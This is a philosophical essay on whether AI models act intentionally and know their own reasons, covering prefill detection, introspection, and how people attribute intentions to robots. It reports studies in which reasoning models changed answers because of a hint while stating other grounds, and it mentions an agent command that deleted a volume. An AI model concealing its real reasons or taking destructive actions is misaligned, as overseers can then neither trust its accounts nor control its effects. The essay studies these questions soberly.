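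A person can recognise an old email as their own from its style, without remembering what they meant by it. Newer models seem to rely partly on such cues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text that favoured the other option. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether anyone had inserted any of its text, it detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported one when there was none. With more detailed prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

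The researchers also recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. Often it did only one of the two.

| Inserted text | Detected it but went along with it | Returned to its preference without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models detected the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. In programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, and Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags as a sign that it hadn't written a message. An outside investigator would use the same kinds of evidence.

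Returning to a preference looks more like acting on an intention, since the model corrects its output. But a model that usually prefers indie games may simply prefer them again when asked again. Wang and colleagues accept that their experiments can't easily distinguish a repeated preference from the model recognizing that the text wasn't its own.

Experiments on injected thoughts give another reason for caution. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B often classified this as interference with its activations, and it performed near chance at distinguishing the prompt from actual interference. It may have detected only that something was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that models could detect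 an injection when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, though it used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model.

These studies didn't test prefills. A general sense that something is unusual can't explain Lindsey's prefill result, because injecting the concept of bread led the model to accept the word "bread", while injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect.

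### The shopping list again

Anscombe holds that practical knowledge doesn't rest on observation. She compares it to the shopping list a man follows as he fills his basket. In the prefill experiment, the model is more like a shopper who finds bread in the bag at home and checks the list to see whether they meant to buy it. If someone has secretly added "bread" to the list, the shopper will conclude that they did.

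The model is in a better position than Anscombe's detective, who has only a record of what the man bought. But it is still checking a finished output against an earlier state, and it has to read the output to do so. A shopper reaching for the butter knows that he is getting butter without looking in the basket.

The prefill experiment tests only how a model answers by looking back at what it wrote. People also answer such questions by looking back. Someone who says "Tuesday" when they meant "Thursday" may notice the slip only on hearing it, and we don't doubt that they know which day they meant. But we also have reason to think that this person usually knows what they are saying as they say it, and the experiment doesn't test whether the same is true of a model.

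It also can't show that the model's earlier state is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase Anscombe took from Aquinas. Lindsey supplied the word "bread", so no state of the model produced it. In the rhyme experiment, a state of the model helped produce the line, but nobody asked the model what it was about to write.

The two experiments could be combined. At the line break, researchers could copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the model which word will end the next line. They would then replace "rabbit" with "green" in both the original and the copy. If the answer and the line both changed to "green", the same state would be guiding both the writing and the model's account of it. That would be much closer to practical knowledge than the prefill results are. The researchers would still have to rule out that the model was just predicting the line, as a friend might predict how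 someone will finish a sentence.

When a model says whether it meant what it wrote, its answer could well be a prediction rather than a report of its own intentions. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that other people wrote most of the text a model is trained on, so the model has had little reason to treat "I" as referring to itself. If a model continuing a Reddit discussion wrote that one of the commenters had mistyped a word, we wouldn't conclude that the model knew its own intentions. It may also treat the assistant in a conversation as one more character and predict whether that character would admit to a slip.

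G. and Lindsey's results weaken this objection a little. The drop in entropy on a model's own text was strongest in the assistant's replies and was absent before the later training, in which the model typically learns only from those replies. So the assistant isn't just one character among many for such a model. But the results show only that the model processes the assistant's words differently, which doesn't settle whether it knows what it is doing with them.

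### Ten carbon copies

Perhaps intentional action doesn't require this much knowledge. In Davidson's example, a man pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper seems to make ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding. In a similar example of Davidson's, a man who writes a will to provide for his children may doubt until his death that it will work, but if it does, he provided for them intentionally.

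In *Success and Knowledge in action*, Kneer defends Anscombe but thinks there is an even stronger objection. While someone is still acting, there may not yet be a truth about whether they will succeed, and if there isn't, they can't know it.

One reply is that people can know what they are doing before they know what they will have done. Someone walking to the station knows that they are doing so, even though a closed road may stop them from getting there. This reply works well for actions that take time and allow corrections, but less well for the copier, who may be making only nine copies while he hopes he is making ten.

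The same uncertainty affects a model that has planned to end a line with "rabbit". Because sampling is random, an unlikely token could change how the line ends. If Davidson is right about the copier, this doesn't prevent the model from ending the line with "rabbit" intentionally, because acting intentionally doesn't require knowing that one will succeed.

But the copier doubts only whether he is succeeding. He knows that he is trying to make ten copies, and would press less hard if he learned that one was enough. We don't know whether the model has any grasp of what it is trying to do. The copier's case supports calling the model's outputs intentional only if it does.

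Setiya's weaker requirement is that an agent believe it is doing at least one of the things it is doing. A model could probably report that it was writing a couplet. But anyone who read the conversation could report the same thing, so a correct answer would be poor evidence of knowledge without observation.

### Reasons that go unmentioned

A model may also be wrong about why it wrote something. Many recent models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. They then looked at cases where adding the hint had changed the model's answer to the one the hint suggested. This comparison is the same test as asking whether Larry would still have gone to Gus if Gus had stopped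 offering haircuts.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, they gave other grounds for an answer they would not have given without the hint. The reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

Later work has found the problem outside such experiments too. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a model may defend the same answer to two contradictory questions by reasoning differently each time. Models that reason at length before answering still do this, but less. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of such models, cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason this way. The comparison covered only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

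A professor's opinion counts in favour of an answer, so it can be the model's reason for giving that answer, and not just a cause. If so, the model acted on one reason and stated another. A student who copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out a derivation does the same, but knows where the answer came from. The model may also know its reason and not report it, so leaving out the professor's opinion doesn't by itself show that the model lacks this knowledge.

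Comparing a model's private reasoning with its final answer can help distinguish ignorance from concealment. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies differences between the two in models with public parameters. If the reasoning mentions the hint and the answer doesn't, the model resembles the student. If neither mentions it, researchers have to look for the hint in the activations.

The omissions may even be evidence of planning. *What's the Plan?* argues that a model justifying a suggested answer must already be considering that answer when it starts to write. The written steps would then lead to the answer, as the words of the second line lead to "rabbit". This is plausible, but "must" is too strong, because the hint might make each step slightly more favourable to A without the model representing A as the answer it is working towards. *What's the Plan?* also reports that researchers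 could change a model's answer to a question by adding patterns to its activations. This is better evidence because it tests what effect the represented answer has.

People also explain themselves badly. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many examples in 1977. In one, shoppers were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone asked about it denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about what causes such behaviour, which an onlooker could apply just as well. Opus 4.1 seems to have done something similar when it explained why it had thought of bread.

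So a false explanation doesn't show that someone acted for no reason. But the comparison helps models less than it first appears to. The position of the stockings explains why people chose them but doesn't count in favour of choosing them. The shoppers were wrong about this cause, but their practical knowledge was intact, because they still knew that they were choosing stockings and were trying to pick the best pair. By contrast, a person could sensibly act on the professor's opinion, and would normally be able to say so if they had.

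The omission matters most for the stricter accounts of acting for a reason. Dung's account requires an agent to reflect on its reasons and revise them, which is hard to do if the reason never comes up. If a model wrote "I chose A because the professor did", it could then assess whether the professor knows the subject. When it leaves the professor out, it defends A with an argument that didn't lead to its answer, and refuting that argument may not change the answer.

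## People who explain a robot's behaviour by its reasons

Models' explanations of their own behaviour are often poor, but people watching a machine also explain what it does. In an example from *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026), someone who sees a robotic vacuum cleaner turn towards a doorway may say that it wants to go to the kitchen. If this explanation helps them predict where it will go next, we can ask whether anything more is needed for the machine to be acting on that reason.

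### Dennett and the chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three "stances" we can take to predict what something will do. With the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature, for example to predict that a roof will collapse under snow. With the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will work as its designers meant it to, so a driver expects the car to slow down when they press the brake. With the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

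In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) recount Dennett's example of a chess computer. Its circuits are far too complicated for anyone to predict its moves from physics, and the best programs are too complicated for even their designers to predict from the code. A human opponent does better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it.

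Dennett also holds that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, which would make explaining behaviour by them more than a useful trick. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything by physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict each movement of the broker's fingers and each vibration of the voice. If they don't see that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, they have missed something real. The same could be true of someone who predicted every token of the PocketOS agent's command but never noticed that differently worded commands would also have deleted the volume.

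The Martians' mistake is to describe things only at the lowest level. Dennett's argument therefore gives us a good reason to describe machines at higher levels too, but it is less clear that it shows machines have reasons. Papagni and Koeszegi (2021), in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance*, point out that Dennett himself distinguishes systems that really have beliefs and desires from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they did.

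### What successful prediction leaves out

The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could behave intelligently and only be displaying the intelligence of its programmers. A real example is a chess program that looks up the right move in tables covering every position with seven or fewer pieces. In a winning position, the program always chooses a move that keeps the win, so the intentional stance predicts it perfectly. But nothing in the program represents a pawn's advance as something to prevent when it makes a move, even if we might say that it moved its king to stop the pawn. In this respect it is like the maze learner that turned left because of a stored number.

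Dennett could reply that nobody could store such a table for all of chess, so a program that plays well from the first move must be doing something closer to weighing its options. He would be right, but he would be conceding that what happens inside the program matters.

A wrong reason can also yield correct predictions. In training, "it wants the coin" predicted the CoinRun policy's behaviour as well as "it wants to go right" did. Larry's wish for a cream soda would likewise have led us to expect him at Gus's shop. Dennett could say that the real pattern includes what the policy would do once the coin had moved, which the behavioural tests of intention examine. But then correct predictions so far don't show that an observer has found the right reason.

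Papagni and Koeszegi mention two further objections. Stephen Stich argued that people are often irrational, so a theory that ties having beliefs to acting rationally would deny beliefs to people who plainly have them. Marc Slors complained that Dennett never explains what taking the intentional stance is without mentioning intentions, which makes the account circular.

### The same act by a person and a robot

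Psychologists can study when people take the intentional stance, whatever we think of Dennett's theory. Thellman and colleagues showed 90 Swedish-speaking students eight captioned pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, doing things such as mopping the floor, burning a cake and breaking a glass. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated on a seven-point scale how intentional each behaviour was and how much control Ellis had over it.

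On average, the students rated the woman's behaviour 4.14 for intentionality and the robot's 4.16. They thought the woman had somewhat more control (4.61 against 4.08). They also rated seven kinds of explanation for each behaviour, such as a conscious goal or an uncontrollable event, and only 12 comparisons between the woman and the robot showed a significant difference. In three of these, the students found the robot's mishaps or bad moods slightly easier to explain by a goal than the woman's. For breaking the glass, they rated a goal as an explanation at 2.5 for the robot and 1.6 for the woman.

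The captions gave the students part of an interpretation. One was "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner", and it is hard to lie without meaning to deceive someone, so a student who accepted the caption had already accepted a description under which the behaviour is normally intentional. The experiment shows that people given such a description can interpret a robot's behaviour much as they would a person's, but not that they would have chosen the description themselves. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, have built a platform that could measure how much the wording matters. It uses a language model to describe the same behaviour of a simulated robot in terms of mental states, purposes or mechanisms.

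Other researchers let people explain robots' behaviour in their own words. De Graaf and Malle looked for behaviours that people judge similarly in humans and robots, and reported in 2019 that people's explanations of robots subtly reveal inferences about mental states. In an overview of such findings, Thellman and de Graaf conclude that people explain robots' behaviour in the same ways they explain one another's. People may cite a reason, which can be a belief or a desire, or a mere cause.

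None of this shows whether people think the robot really has the mental states they mention. Thellman and colleagues point out that cartoon viewers understand why Donald Duck is chasing the chipmunks who are after his pancakes, without believing that he exists. Datteri (2025) explains that people's predictions don't help here because, on Dennett's view, two people who ascribe the same beliefs and desires to a robot will predict the same behaviour, even if only one of them thinks those states are real.

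### Calibration or curiosity

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenes, each in three photographs, of the humanoid robot iCub grasping, pointing or looking at things. Participants chose between the two kinds of explanation using a slider under each scene. It ran from a mechanical explanation (scored 0), such as a motor being calibrated, to a mental one (scored 100), such as curiosity.

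The average was 40.73, so people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. But the averages for individual scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, although the robot was the same in all of them. Of the 89 people who had no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Their individual answers tended towards the ends of the scale, as if they thought only one kind of explanation could fit a given movement.

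Marchesi and colleagues stress that the average was significantly above 0. This is a weak test, because nobody could score below 0, so a modest number of mental answers would pass it. They also had no usable comparison with a human being, because when they tried one, participants found it very strange to consider whether a person had moved because of something like motor calibration.

### Harmful side effects

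In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported that people's moral views affect what they call intentional. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 82% of those who read that the programme harmed the environment said the chairman harmed it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read that it helped the environment said he helped it intentionally. For a second story, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, the figures were 77% for harm and 30% for help.

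The chairman resembles Anscombe's man who pumps poisoned water and says he is only doing his job. By Anscombe's test, neither brings about the side effect intentionally. Most of Knobe's participants, however, said the chairman caused the harm intentionally, though they did not say this about the help. The pattern may not be universal, since *Assessing the Replicability of the Knobe Effect*, a study in Persian of 416 Iranian students, did not find it in any of its scenarios. *The Group Knobe Effect* found a similar asymmetry when the agent was a group of people, so the pattern doesn't depend on the agent having a single mind.

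A robot's appearance may affect whether people judge its side effects as they would a human's. *You Did That on Purpose!* compared a human, an android that closely resembles a person, and a humanoid robot that looks more like a machine. People judged harmful side effects to be more intentional than helpful ones when the human or the android caused them, but not when the humanoid did.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 Americans about a side effect that happens partly by luck. In the story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants read that Jarvis was a human employee, others that it was a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain washed the danger away.

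Participants ascribed knowledge and desire to all three kinds of Jarvis to much the same degree. They were no more inclined to say that the robot merely "had information" than to say this of the employee. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people look for a human to hold responsible once there are victims.

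Fine-tuned language models show the asymmetry too. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that models showed little of it after their initial training but judged harmful side effects to be more intentional after fine-tuning. So we can't avoid this influence by asking a language model to judge whether another machine acted intentionally.

### Is action ascribed or discovered?

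Some philosophers have thought that there is nothing to discover beyond such judgements. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1949 that "He did it" mainly ascribes responsibility, as a judge's ruling does, rather than describing what happened. If so, a robot acts when we hold it responsible for what happened, and looking inside it would be irrelevant.

Peter Geach objected that we often say "he did it" without holding anyone to account, as in "If he did it, he will have left fingerprints". The words must therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on ascribing responsibility. Hart, who had held that they ascribe responsibility, later gave up the view.

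A more modest version applies only to blame. Stuart and Kneer say that the public often decides whether someone is blameworthy, and that widespread blaming of machines would in time gain legal and moral weight even if it began as a mistake. That may well be right, since societies do decide whom to hold liable. But they can't decide what someone was aiming at this way. Even if all the neighbours agreed that the gardener had meant to kill the grass, the gardener would still have thought the can contained weed killer.

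The experiments make it harder to accept the stronger version, on which ascription settles whether a robot acts intentionally. If an android and a machine-like robot ran the same policy and polluted a river as a side effect, one might count as polluting it intentionally and the other not, just because their faces differ. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, found that people see more of a mind in a robot when it suffers harm, but that harm can't change why the robot acted as it did earlier. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one AI agent's immoral act led people to credit AIs in general with more capacity for wrongdoing, while a human's immoral act had no such effect on their view of humans. On the ascription view, one chatbot's misconduct could therefore help make an unrelated robot vacuum cleaner count as an agent.

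A defender could answer that only careful, well-informed ascriptions count. But a well-informed observer would need to know which of the robot's states produced the movement and what would have changed it. The observer's ascription would then be a report of those facts.

### Between a tool and an agent

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, object to classifying everything as either intentional action or mere behaviour. If whatever a machine does is mere behaviour, then working with one is always tool use, however much it learns and responds. They think philosophers reach this conclusion because they require too much of agents. Davidson held that someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and much else, so a creature has either a whole network of beliefs or none. Strasser and Wilby reply that children acquire such abilities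 gradually and can do things with adults long before they have the whole network.

They propose a fourth stance for machines that people interact with socially. We should treat such a machine as fully rational about means but not at all rational about ends. It can find the best way to reach a goal, but a designer or user has supplied the goal, and the machine can't assess or reconsider it. We should expect it to be rational about means only within the domain it was designed for.

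This describes the searching maze learner very well, but it fits other machines less well. The arm that put soup in a basket falls short of it, since an arm that was fully rational about means would have followed the basket when someone moved it five centimetres. Language models go beyond it, because they also respond to ends. GPT-4 refused to translate instructions for making an explosive once the user had named the explosive, which we wouldn't expect from a system that ignored its user's aims. The refusal may come from training rather than reflection, but the machine's part is still no longer confined to means.

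### Whether lay users have a choice

Papagni and Koeszegi argue that treating complex robots as if they had intentions is the only workable way for people without technical training to understand and predict them in everyday life. They consider it ethical to design robots that encourage this, provided users know beforehand what they are dealing with. They set aside the question of whether machines really have intentions, and suggest that researchers speak of "seemingly intentional behaviour" to avoid confusion.

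The slider experiment is some evidence against "only", because most people who knew nothing about robots leaned towards mechanical explanations. But they were choosing from sentences the experimenters had written. Knowing that "the motor is being calibrated" sounds right doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do next.

An experiment could instead have people watch the arm put soup in the basket several times, explain what it was doing, and then predict where it would drop the can once the basket had moved. Those who said it was trying to get the soup into the basket would probably expect it to drop the can in the basket's new location, and they would be wrong. People can find an explanation by reasons natural, or even unavoidable, when it misleads them.

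### Biggs on Anscombe

Biggs (2018), in *Non-human intention and meaning-making*, argues that social robots undermine Anscombe's account of intention. A robot with a programmed objective can change its intermediate steps when something is in the way, predict the results of its actions, and make decisions that its programmers never foresaw. When such robots blend into our surroundings so well that we stop noticing which agents are human, Biggs sees no benefit in reserving intention for people. On this view, the concept applies to anything that acts purposively to meet an objective.

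Biggs is right that Anscombe's questions can be put to robots, and that a programmer's intentions don't explain everything a learning robot does. But neither Biggs's definition nor that of Ward and colleagues excludes thermostats. There may also be a difference even if we fail to notice one. A detective following Anscombe's shopper may be unable to tell whether the man meant to buy margarine or mistook it for butter, but it was a mistake, because the man had butter on his list.

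Biggs also agrees with Anscombe that saying "I meant to do that" doesn't make it true. The same holds when someone else says it for the robot. An onlooker who answers the question "Why?" for the robot is in the detective's position, however well the answer fits what the robot did.
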